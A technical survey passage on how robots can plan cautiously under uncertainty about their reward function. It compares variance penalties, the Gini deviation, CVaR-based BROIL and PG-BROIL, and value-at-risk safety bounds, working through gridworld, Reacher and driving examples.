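The rule comes from investment theory. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, argued that investors do not, and should not, simply maximise expected return. An investor who did would put everything into the security with the highest expected return and would have no reason to diversify. Markowitz proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable, and trade one against the other at some rate. That rate is the coefficient $c$, the amount of expected return that the agent will give up to remove one unit of variance.

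Markowitz suggested computing the *efficient* portfolios, those with the least variance for their expected return and the most expected return for their variance. The investor would look at the available combinations and pick one, without having to name a rate in advance. A designer could do the same with a robot's plans, which is easier than guessing a suitable value of $c$.

He also explained why the number of securities is a poor measure of diversification. A portfolio of sixty railway shares is riskier than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. The variance of a portfolio therefore depends on the *covariances* between its securities, which measure how far their returns move together. For a robot, the squares on a route take the place of the securities, and ten squares of the same unfamiliar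 terrain tend to turn out badly together, as ten railway shares do.

### Penalties for each state and for the whole plan

The planner can subtract the variance once, from the return of the whole plan, or separately for each state. For a route $\xi$ through states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ the *whole-plan penalty* gives the score

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_t r(s_t; w)\Big] - c\,\mathrm{Var}_w\Big(\sum_t r(s_t; w)\Big)$$

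and the *per-state penalty* gives

$$\sum_t \Big(\mathbb{E}_w\left[r(s_t; w)\right] - c\,\mathrm{Var}_w\left(r(s_t; w)\right)\Big)$$

The expected returns are the same in both formulas, so the scores differ only in how they add up the variance. The link between them is the standard rule for the variance of a sum:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t r(s_t)\Big) = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}\left(r(s_t)\right) + 2\sum_{t<u} \mathrm{Cov}\left(r(s_t), r(s_u)\right)$$

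The per-state penalty leaves out the covariances. In return, it leaves the agent with an ordinary planning problem, just as the per-state minimum does.

On the short route to the goal, terrains X and Y each have a variance of 8 across the three hypotheses. Their covariance is −4, because a hypothesis that makes one terrain bad makes the other fine. The per-state penalty uses the sum of the variances, 8 + 8 = 16. The whole-plan penalty also includes twice the covariance, so it uses 8 + 8 − 8 = 8.

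Covariances can also be positive, and then the per-state penalty is too small. If a route crosses ten squares of terrain X, the variances of the separate squares add up to 80. But X is worth the same on all ten squares, so the variance of the total is 800. The per-state formula misses this because it treats the squares as independent. Since a per-state variance penalty can be too large on one route and too small on another, it is less predictable than the per-state minimum, which is never more optimistic than the whole-plan minimum.

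### The short way at different coefficients

The short way has an expected return of 4, so with coefficient $c$ it scores $4 - 16c$ under the per-state penalty and $4 - 8c$ under the whole-plan penalty. The detour scores 3 and staying put scores 0 whatever $c$ is, because neither has any variance.

| Coefficient $c$ | Short way, per-state score | Short way, whole-plan score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
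| 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | −12 | −4 |

While the detour is open, the robot can give up 1 in expected return to remove a variance of 8. With the whole-plan penalty, it takes the detour if $c$ is above 1/8, and with the per-state penalty, if $c$ is above 1/16. Both choices are reasonable, and a designer who dislikes risk might well want the detour.

When the detour closes, the robot stays put if $c$ is above 1/4 under the per-state penalty, or above 1/2 under the whole-plan penalty. This choice is much harder to defend, because taking the short way is better under every hypothesis. Showing the designer the efficient plans wouldn't rule out the mistake either, because staying put has a lower variance than the short way and so counts as efficient.

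Scoring the whole plan at once solved this problem completely when we used minima, but with variances it only doubles the coefficient at which the problem appears. The missing covariances therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Good news counted as risk

Subtracting the variance penalizes returns above the mean as well as below it. The short way returns 2, 2 and 8 under the three hypotheses. If the third return were also 2, the variance would be zero and the plan would score 2 at any coefficient. Raising that return from 2 to 8 adds 2 to the mean and 8 to the variance, so at $c = 1$ the score drops from 2 to −4, and the robot rejects the short way because it might return more than expected.

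Economists have long known about this flaw. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with four equally likely states. One prospect pays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another pays 1, 2, 3 and 5. An investor who subtracts the full variance from the mean scores the first at 1.25 and the second at 0.56, and so rejects the second even though it pays one unit more in the fourth state and the same in the others.

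They also find that the rule behaves sensibly as long as no possible return exceeds the mean by more than $1/(2c)$. The best return of the short way is 4 above the mean, so the limit is $c = 1/8$. Above that value, improving the best case lowers the plan's score.

In one portfolio example from Maccheroni and colleagues, an investor divides her wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. In its best state, which has a probability of 10%, the risky asset pays 1.05 per unit invested, and the investor borrows to hold 2.08 times her wealth in it. When that payoff rises to 3 and everything else stays the same, her holding shrinks to 0.06 times her wealth. The result resembles the pot of gold, but a mean-variance planner may treat the possible gain as risk, whereas a worst-case planner ignores its size.

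Maccheroni and colleagues repair the rule by capping a prospect's high payoffs before computing the mean and variance. They set the cap at the highest level where raising a payoff doesn't lower the score. For the short way at $c = 1$, the cap reduces the return of 8 to 2.75, and the plan scores 2.125. The robot then goes to the goal when the detour is closed. As $c$ grows, the repaired score falls towards 2, the plan's lowest return, but never below it. Increasing $c$ from 0 therefore moves the repaired rule from expected reward towards the whole-plan minimum.

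### Units and certain harms

Even a designer who is happy with the ordinary rule has trouble choosing $c$, because its meaning depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the task unchanged, but it raises the expected return of the short way to 40 and its variance to 800. With $c = 0.3$ and the whole-plan penalty, the plan's score falls from 1.6 to −200, so a robot that would have gone to the goal now stays at home. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation would avoid this, since the standard deviation grows in proportion to the rewards. This penalty would still count good surprises as risk, though, and the robot would stay at home if the multiple were above about 1.4.

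The planner's choice also depends on the reference point. If the short way is worth zero under every hypothesis, it has no variance, and a whole-plan planner takes it regardless of the coefficient on the variance penalty.

Liampas warns that a large coefficient could also make an agent choose a harmful action because it is certain how bad the action is. Suppose the robot is blocking a road and has to move, and the only alternative to the short way is a ditch worth −3 under all three hypotheses. Under the whole-plan penalty with $c = 1$, the ditch scores −3 and the short way −4, so the robot drives into the ditch. Under the per-state penalty, it would do so at any coefficient above 7/16.

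### A gridworld study of the trade-off

Liampas tested variance penalties on posteriors that an agent learns by asking questions. His method, Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design, builds on the questioning method of Mindermann and colleagues. He worked alone, with guidance from a fellowship programme and limited computing power.

The robot moves in a 12 by 12 grid with walls, a starting square and some goal squares that end the episode. The reward is a linear function of each square's features, minus a small penalty for every step. The robot starts with a set of candidate weight vectors, all equally probable. In each query, it presents a handful of reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour in a given grid.

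The method adds batches of training environments. For each batch, the agent collects several environments and chooses the query it expects to be most informative across all of them, rather than asking everything about one environment. It gets a separate answer for each environment, updates its posterior after each answer, and carries the posterior over to the next batch. The agent learns more from several environments than from one because two reward functions that produce the same route in one grid may produce different routes in another.

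With batches of five environments and five queries per batch, the agent found the true reward function after 30 updates. With ten environments per batch, it needed only 10 updates, all from a single query. Each update needs its own answer, so that query required ten answers. A version confined to one environment came close to the optimum after about 50 queries but never reached it.

For planning, Liampas gave a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, a cautious reward for each state, which he computed from weights sampled from the posterior. He tried four settings:

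- the mean reward minus the variance, with a coefficient of 1
- the mean reward minus the variance, with a coefficient of 100
- the lowest reward among 10 sampled weight vectors
- the lowest reward among 100 sampled weight vectors

He compared the cautious planner with one that used the mean reward and with one that knew the true reward function. After each batch, all three planned routes in the same large set of test grids. Across those grids, he then averaged each route's regret and the variance of its total reward.

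Of the four settings, a coefficient of 1 best combined low regret with low variance and led to optimal behaviour soonest. With this setting, the planner consistently chose lower-variance routes than the mean-reward planner, but it earned much less reward while the posterior was still wide. The loss fell abruptly to almost nothing once the agent had nearly identified the true reward function, which was also when the mean-reward planner became optimal.

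It is less clear what the agent gained in exchange for the lost reward. The variance in this experiment measures disagreement among the agent's own hypotheses, while the regret measures performance on the intended task, where the cautious agent did worse. This is roughly what one would expect from Ramachandran and Amir's result. Maximising expected reward also minimises expected shortfall, so a comparison of average regret is likely to favour the planner that takes no precautions, provided its posterior is accurate. Liampas reports averages, but a fairer test of caution would look at the worst runs or count how often each robot did something disastrous.

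The planner subtracts the variance of each square's reward separately, but Liampas evaluates it by the variance of the whole route's reward, which includes the covariances between squares. All squares share one set of weights, so squares with similar features have rewards that rise and fall together across the hypotheses. A planner that subtracted the whole route's variance would have penalized the quantity he measured, and might have given up less reward for the same reduction in variance.

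Liampas's clearest illustration of blindness to success is a pair of pictures showing routes through a single grid, one for the coefficient of 100 and one for the minimum over 100 samples. These were the two most cautious settings. In both, the robot prefers to stay close to its starting square, which he attributes to the large penalty for variance compared with the small gain in reward. The pictures don't establish that a good route existed under every hypothesis, so some of this caution may have been justified. Liampas regards blindness to success as a major flaw of simple penalties and cites work by Greenberg and colleagues as a possible remedy.

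In another trial, closer to the lava problem, Liampas set some features to zero in the early batches and introduced them gradually over six batches, so the robot kept meeting terrain it had never seen. With two queries per batch and five environments in each, the robot reached optimal behaviour after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all features were present from the start. While the robot was very uncertain, the cautious planner's routes had almost half the variance of the mean-reward planner's.

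That speed is somewhat suspicious. Six batches of ten updates make 60, so after 40 the robot had seen only four batches, and by Liampas's description some features should still have been missing. It possibly learned so fast because the agent chose from a fixed set of candidate reward functions. Answers about familiar features can then single out one candidate, which also fixes the weights of features the robot has never seen. Alice's views on grass would not determine her views on lava in this way.

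Liampas mostly acknowledges the other limits. A program that knew the true reward function answered the queries, whereas a person would have to judge reward functions without knowing the right one, and would find that hard to do from a list of weights. He tested only one way of selecting queries, because the better ones needed too much computation. He also tried only two coefficients, a hundredfold apart, which is too few to show much about the shape of the trade-off. The best setting was the lowest he tried, so a lower one might have done better, and the value of 1 is meaningful only on his scale of rewards.

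### Variance across time steps

Some risk-averse learning methods penalise a third kind of variance, that of the reward *across the time steps* of an episode. This sounds like the per-state penalty, but these methods assume a known reward function and compare the rewards the agent receives at different steps. An agent that receives a reward of −1 for each move and 20 at the goal has a high variance in this sense, even if it knows every reward exactly and nothing happens by chance.

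Researchers adopted this measure because it is easier to optimise than the variance of the return and gives an upper bound on it. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a safe route can count as riskier under this measure when the goal is worth more. In the paper's maze, every move gives a reward of −1, except that one square on the most direct route gives −15, −1 or 13 at random, with an average of −1. A slightly longer route avoids this square, so its return has no variance, whatever the goal is worth. But the variance across time steps on that route rises from 10 to 36.4 when the value of the goal rises from 10 to 20.

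The learning method that they examine, *mean-variance policy iteration*, replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y$$

where $\lambda$ is the risk coefficient and $y$ is the agent's average reward per step so far. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and an agent that has earned −1 per step because it hasn't found the goal yet. If the goal is worth 40, its modified reward is 40 − 160 − 8 = −128. An ordinary move has a modified reward of −0.9. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so, leaving discounting aside, the agent does better by wandering about until time runs out than by reaching the goal.

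In the experiments, this method found the safe route when the goal was worth 20 but failed when it was worth 40. In a lunar-landing simulation, the modification turned the large reward for landing into a negative one, and the craft didn't land. Three methods that penalise the variance of the total return also did worse when the goal reward rose from 20 to 40, although the safe route's variance stayed at zero. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the methods' learning updates, which contain the square of the return and are therefore sensitive to its size.

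Their alternative is the *Gini deviation*, half the average distance between two independent draws $G_1$ and $G_2$ of the return:

$$D(G) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,|G_1 - G_2|\,\right]$$

Gini deviation doesn't square anything, so it grows in proportion to the rewards. In the landing task, one half of the ground gave a large random bonus that averaged zero. The Gini method earned about as much reward as a risk-neutral agent and landed more often on the half without the bonus. In simulated robots, the method based on time steps learned to avoid noisy regions when staying in the right area was enough, but failed when the robot had to travel a long way to reduce the noise.

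All of these tasks have known reward functions and random payouts, so they don't test caution about what the designer wanted. The Gini deviation could still be useful for that, because when $\lambda$ is at most 1, a higher return under one hypothesis can't lower a plan's score. Subtracting $\lambda D$ from the mean gives a weighted average of the possible returns, with weights that fall steadily from $1 + \lambda$ for the worst to $1 - \lambda$ for the best, so none of them is negative. The Gini deviation of the short way across the three hypotheses is 4/3, so at $\lambda = 1$ the plan scores 2.67 and the robot sets off.

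### Which variance is hard to plan with

Mean-variance planning has a reputation for being intractable because of a result about outcome randomness. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected return while keeping the variance below a given limit. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

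Their proof shows that finding a zero-variance policy can require splitting a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums, a well-known hard problem when the numbers are large. Take the list 3, 5 and 8. With probability one half, the episode ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, as in 3 + 5 − 8. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give approximate algorithms, whose running time grows with the size of the rewards. In 2025, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* still described the problem as lacking an efficient approach.

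Part of the difficulty is that the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already received. In another of their examples, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and at the second step the agent can take a further 1 or decline it. If it takes the 1 only after getting 0, its return is always 1 and has no variance. An agent that is averse enough to variance will therefore decline the second reward after getting the first. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, find the same kind of waste when every reward is known and only the next state is random. Their agent can get 4 in one state and 10 in the other, but if the coefficient on the variance penalty is above 1/5, it prefers 4 and 8 because the total varies less. They propose penalising only the difference between the reward the agent receives and the reward it could have predicted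 for its action.

Reward uncertainty is much easier to handle, provided the penalty applies to the variance of the *expected* return across hypotheses. Let $x$ list how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, let $\bar r$ be the mean rewards, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of covariances between rewards. The planner then solves

$$\max_x\; \bar r^\top x - c\, x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

under the same linear constraints on visit frequencies as in worst-case planning. The expected return is linear in $x$, and the penalty is a convex quadratic, a bowl-shaped function without false low points. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. This is Markowitz's portfolio problem again, with visits in place of investments, and it needs only the means and covariances of the rewards. For small problems, then, computing cost is a weak reason to prefer the per-state penalty.

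A similar method replaces the variance with the standard deviation. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes an earlier result by Delage and Mannor for rewards that follow a multivariate normal distribution. To get the highest return that it can guarantee with 95% probability, the agent should maximise the expected return minus about 1.64 times the standard deviation, $\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma\, x}$. This problem is also tractable. The coefficient then has a meaning that doesn't depend on the units of reward, but the 95% guarantee holds only if the assumed distribution is right. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that finding the best guarantee of this kind is also NP-hard for general reward distributions.

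The easy version has a drawback when the best policy is random. Suppose the robot flips a coin to choose between crossing terrain X and terrain Y. Its expected reward is −2 under the first two hypotheses and +1 under the third, which gives a variance of 2, compared with 8 for always crossing X. Under the convex objective, the coin flip counts as diversification, which is correct for a fleet of robots, or for one robot that makes the trip many times. But a robot that makes the trip once crosses only one terrain, and the reward it receives still has a variance of 8. To protect that single trip, the planner would have to penalise outcome randomness as well, and the problem would then include Mannor and Tsitsiklis's as a special case.

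## Weighing the worst tail of possible returns

A variance penalty can make a robot reject a plan because the plan might do unexpectedly well. The robot avoids this mistake by considering only the plan's worst possible returns. It ranks the reward hypotheses by the plan's return under each, takes the worst few per cent, and averages their returns. Brown and colleagues propose blending this average with the plan's expected return over all the hypotheses.

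Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the mean reward is too risky for driving or medicine, because it accepts terrible results under some plausible hypotheses as long as others make up for them. They also argue that planning for the worst case is too cautious. A robot might avoid a patch of red flooring because it could conceivably be lava, and a driverless car that plans only for improbable disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway. Brown and colleagues therefore let the user set the balance between the two.

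### Value at risk and CVaR

Finance has two standard measures of the worst fraction $q$ of returns, such as the worst 5%. *Value at risk* is the return at the edge of this tail, so with $q$ = 5% the plan has a 95% chance of doing at least this well. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return inside the tail. Many papers state the level as $\alpha = 1 - q$, so their $\alpha = 0.95$ refers to the worst 5%.

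Suppose a plan returns 10 with a probability of 96% and −1,000 otherwise. Its value at risk at 5% is 10, because the loss has a probability of only 4% and this measure ignores the size of losses within the worst 5% of outcomes. The plan's CVaR at the same level is −798.

Value at risk can also mislead when risks are combined. Suppose two unfamiliar terrains each have an independent 4% chance of being worth −100 and are otherwise worth 0. At the 5% level, each has a value at risk of 0, but a route across both has a value at risk of −100, because the chance that at least one is bad is 7.8%. The CVaR is −80 for each terrain and about −103 for the route. The CVaR of a combination is never worse than the sum of the CVaRs of its parts, which is one of the conditions for what the finance literature calls a *coherent* risk measure.

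For a finite list of hypotheses, the edge of the tail may fall in the middle of one hypothesis's probability. Brown and colleagues therefore use a definition that works for any distribution:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X) = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a guess at the edge of the tail. The formula subtracts from $\sigma$ the average amount by which returns fall short of it, multiplied by $1/q$. In the running example, the short way returns 2, 2 and 8. For the worst third of hypotheses, $q = 1/3$, so a guess of 2 gives 2 − 0 = 2 and a guess of 3 gives 3 − 3 × 2/3 = 1. No guess gives more than 2, so the CVaR is 2.

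The same formula explains why CVaR satisfies *dominance*, the principle that a plan shouldn't score lower than another if it does at least as well under every hypothesis. Raising a return never increases a shortfall, so it can't lower the result for any guess. If the best return of the short way rose from 8 to 80, its CVaR would stay at 2 and its mean would rise from 4 to 28. With a large enough variance penalty, the improved plan would score lower than the original.

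### Blending the tail with the mean

Brown and colleagues call their method Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL. It gives a policy the score

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_w\left[w^\top \mu_\pi\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q\left(w^\top \mu_\pi\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent maximises expected reward, and at $\lambda = 0$ it considers only the tail. Shrinking the tail until it contains only the worst hypothesis turns the second term into the whole-plan minimum. Unlike the variance coefficient, $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies both terms by 10.

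With the tail set to the worst third, the short way scores $4\lambda + 2(1-\lambda) = 2 + 2\lambda$ and the detour scores 3. The robot takes the short way if $\lambda$ is above one half and the detour if it is below. When the detour closes, the short way scores at least 2 and staying put scores 0, so the robot goes to the goal at every setting of $\lambda$. Changing the tail fraction doesn't alter this.

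This protection depends on applying CVaR to the whole plan, because applying it state by state brings back blindness to success. If the robot took the worst third separately for each state, the short way would have a tail score of −4, as it does under the per-state minimum. The blend would then be $8\lambda - 4$, and with the detour closed the robot would stay at home whenever $\lambda$ was below one half.

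The robot also takes the pot of gold in more cases than under worst-case planning. If the gold is worth +100 with probability 0.999 and −1 otherwise, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is about 98, so the robot takes it at any $\lambda$. At even odds the tail average is −1 but the expected return is 49.5, so the robot takes the gold if the weight on the mean is above about 2%.

### From sampled rewards to a policy

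BROIL starts with $N$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_N$ sampled from the posterior, each with probability $1/N$. As in worst-case planning, visit frequencies $x$ represent the policy, whose return under hypothesis $i$ is $r_i^\top x$. The planner solves

$$\max_{x,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \ \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i} r_i^\top x + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i} z_i\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \ge \sigma - r_i^\top x,\ \ z_i \ge 0$$

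together with the usual constraints that some policy could produce the frequencies $x$. Each $z_i$ is the shortfall under one hypothesis. The solver picks the visit frequencies and the edge of the tail at the same time. To recover the policy, the agent divides the frequency of each action in a state by the total for that state.

The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software solves the problem in polynomial time. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about 119 seconds on a laptop, not counting posterior sampling. Brown and colleagues compare this with a CVaR method for known rewards and random outcomes, which took two hours on a grid of similar size.

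BROIL measures the tail only across reward hypotheses. Like the convex variance penalty, it averages over the agent's random choices of action before comparing hypotheses, so it doesn't protect against bad luck on a single trip.

### Ageing machines

In the first experiment, a factory has many ageing machines, and at each of four ages it can replace a machine's parts or do nothing. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail that grows with the machine's age. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and defined the tail as the worst 1%.

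At $\lambda = 1$ the policy never replaces any parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. At $\lambda = 0$ it always replaces them at the last stage and does so with some probability at the second and third. A random choice makes sense here because a factory with many machines can replace the parts in some of them. Brown and colleagues report large gains in CVaR for a small loss of expected return, but show the trade-off only in charts.

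### Comparing the plan with the demonstrator

CVaR still depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. Brown and colleagues offer a second version of BROIL that settles this by subtracting the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis:

$$r_i^\top x - r_i^\top x_{\text{demo}}$$

They call this quantity *baseline regret*, although it compares the plan with the demonstrator's behaviour rather than with the best plan. That behaviour serves as the reference point, much as the average features from training did for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

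Suppose the demonstrator took the short way. Measured relative to the short way's return, the detour's return has a mean of −1 and averages −5 over its worst third, so the robot follows the demonstrator at every $\lambda$. A robot using plain returns would instead take the detour for any $\lambda$ below one half.

Brown and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid of white and red cells whose rewards were unknown. A single demonstration stayed on white cells all the way to the exit, which suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much. It also didn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest path to the exit runs through red. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set the tail to the worst 5%.

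When the objective counted only the worst tail of returns, the demonstrator-relative version avoided red cells completely, but the plain version took a short cut through one. Some hypotheses made white cells costly too, and red cells only slightly worse, so a long path over white cells was also risky. Being cautious about total return can therefore mean taking a shorter path, even through a cell that is suspected of being worse.

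The baselines were maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, and LPAL, a worst-case method that penalises the largest deviation from the demonstrator's feature counts. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produced a very random policy that sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL avoided red but was often slow to leave, because it was designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts closely. Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior, and the demonstrator-relative version beat both baselines on expected return and CVaR.

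This comparison favours BROIL by design. Brown and colleagues chose no true reward function and scored every method on its performance under the posterior, which BROIL's linear program optimises. The experiment shows that the two older methods can be improved on by that measure, but not whether the robot would have done what the demonstrator wanted.

### Learning the policy by trial and error

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of how the environment responds to actions. Javed and colleagues drop both requirements with a version called PG-BROIL, which uses a *policy gradient*, a method that repeatedly adjusts a policy to make rewarding actions more likely. Each round has four steps:

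1. The agent runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. It scores the recorded episodes under every reward hypothesis and estimates the policy's return under each.
3. It finds the edge of the tail by trying each of the estimated returns as $\sigma$ in the CVaR formula.
4. It adjusts the policy to earn more, giving extra weight to the hypotheses in the tail.

In the last step, each hypothesis is weighted by its probability times a multiplier, which is $\lambda$ outside the tail and $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/q$ inside it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a 5% tail ($q = 0.05$), the multipliers are 0.5 and 10.5, so a hypothesis under which the policy is doing badly gets 21 times the weight of an equally probable one outside the tail. The agent has to score the same experience many times, but it doesn't need to collect any more.

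Javed and colleagues first tried tasks with a given prior over rewards. In one, a simulated point robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey region. Crossing was worth 40 or 50 with a combined probability of 70% and −500 with a probability of 5%, and its average value was +5. At high $\lambda$ the robot drove straight through, and at low $\lambda$ it took a longer path that avoided almost all of the region. Training became unstable at $\lambda = 0$, which therefore did worse than $\lambda = 0.2$ on both expected return and CVaR.

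They then inferred rewards from a few human preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot has to collect litter and stay out of a grey border, and it learns from three preferences. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target, and it learns from five. Reacher has an uncertain region that no demonstration enters. This region is never near the target in training, but it sometimes blocks the way at test time. The table gives averages per test episode.

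| Method | TrashBot: litter collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (copies actions) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL (imitates the demonstrator) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL (GAIL with CVaR over random outcomes) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Preference-based learning (most likely reward) | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
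| Bayesian REX (mean reward) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, because PG-BROIL infers its posterior the same way but plans differently. The Reacher task resembles the lava problem. The demonstrations gave no information about the uncertain region, so its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the hypotheses, and the mean happened to be positive. The mean-reward planner often entered the region. PG-BROIL mostly stayed out and spent about as much time on the target as the mean-reward planner did. However, the results varied a lot between episodes and come from only three training runs.

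In TrashBot the cautious planner also did the task much better, which is surprising if caution lowers reward. Javed and colleagues explain that the mean reward function gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for picking up litter, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so a planner that also had to do well under those was better off collecting litter. The agent that planned with the most likely reward function had a strong incentive to collect litter too, but Javed and colleagues suspect that its training got stuck on the easy reward for staying in the white area. Part of PG-BROIL's lead may therefore come from easier learning.

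This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's result that planning for the mean reward is best on average over the posterior. Each of these tasks has one true reward function, and hedging happened to help under that function.

In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 (hits landed minus hits taken), while none of the five baselines scored above 1.7. The mean reward function put a high weight on hitting the opponent and didn't account for the risk of being hit. For both TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the value of $\lambda$ that worked best, 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. A user who doesn't know the true reward function couldn't pick the best setting this way, so the reported margins are probably larger than that user would get.

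### Value at risk as a safety check

Value at risk is hard to optimise but easy to measure for an existing policy. Brown and Niekum (2017) used it to bound a policy's regret in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which preceded BROIL. They sample reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's regret under each, and sort the results. With 500 samples, the 95th percentile is roughly the 475th value. They use the 483rd instead, to be 95% confident that sampling error hasn't made the bound too low. They also fix the total size of the reward weights, because rescaling a reward function would otherwise change the policy's regret.

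In 200 random grid worlds, this method gave an average upper bound on regret of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The true regret was within the bound 98% of the time. An older theoretical bound would require 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee 0.94.

Brown and Niekum's driving test is a good argument against pure worst-case reasoning. They used their method to rank three policies from one demonstration of safe driving. The worst-case alternative assumes all the reward weight falls on the feature where a policy differs most from the demonstration.

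| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound on regret | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, behind the driver that aims at other cars, because the safe driver's lane habits differ most from the demonstrator's. A reward function that puts so much weight on lanes fits the demonstration poorly, but the worst-case bound does not account for fit.

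A robot can also use the bound to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. Brown and Niekum's *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017) describes a hospital robot that keeps asking for demonstrations of how to lift a patient until its bound falls below a set limit. In a small grid, the value-at-risk bound fell below 0.0074 after two demonstrations, while the worst-case bound did so only after a third, which added no information about the reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to choose which demonstrations to request.

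### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, plan with value at risk directly. Their *percentile criterion* looks for the policy with the highest return $y$ that it can guarantee with a chosen probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\left(r^\top x_\pi \ge y\right) \ge 1 - q$$

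*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that this approach becomes worst-case planning at a confidence level of 100%. When rewards are normally distributed and the confidence level is 95%, it is equivalent to a penalty of 1.64 standard deviations.

CVaR takes almost the same form in that case. The worst 5% of a normal distribution averages about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so BROIL's score becomes the expected return minus $2.06(1-\lambda)$ standard deviations. At $\lambda = 0.2$, this score is practically identical to the percentile criterion.

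If the posterior is bell-shaped, a tail measure has no advantage over a penalty on the standard deviation. The penalty can't violate dominance there either, because a plan that beats another under every hypothesis of a joint normal distribution must beat it by a constant amount. The two approaches differ when the posterior is lopsided, as it is for the short way, where most of the spread comes from one good surprise.

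### Choosing the tail and filling it

The designer has to choose the tail fraction as well as $\lambda$, and that choice can change the plan. The short way's CVaR stays at 2 until the tail covers more than two thirds of the probability, and then rises. Once the tail covers more than 80%, the short way beats the detour even with no weight on the mean. Brown and colleagues note that risk-sensitive applications typically use tails of 10% or less, but a designer can't tell from this convention which fraction is right for a particular robot.

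Estimating CVaR for a small tail takes many samples. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the worst 1% contains only 20. If a plan has a one in a thousand chance of returning −1,000, there is about a 14% chance that this return appears in none of the samples. A plan that otherwise returns 10 would then appear to have a CVaR of 10, when its true CVaR at the 1% level is −91.

Ruan and colleagues prefer value at risk for this reason. They simulated a choice between two actions with fat-tailed rewards, one slightly better than the other, and gave the decision-maker 1,000 samples of each. Estimates of value at risk identified the better action more reliably than estimates of CVaR, especially when the tails were fattest. Value at risk is more stable because it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are, which is a serious drawback when those outcomes are the reason for being cautious.

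Their own method also allows for errors in the reward distribution by assuming the least favourable distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one. For expected return, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of the norm of the visit frequencies, the same kind of penalty that Gadot and colleagues derive for a coupled reward set. For the percentile criterion, it amounts to requiring a higher confidence level.

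Ruan and colleagues tested a blend of the two on random decision problems and ageing machines, with 100 to 500 reward samples, and it did as well as or better than the alternatives. It achieved higher percentile returns than BROIL on the random problems, but it optimises percentile returns, whereas BROIL optimises CVaR. The purely worst-case planner did poorly on the random problems in most cases, even when judged by percentile returns.

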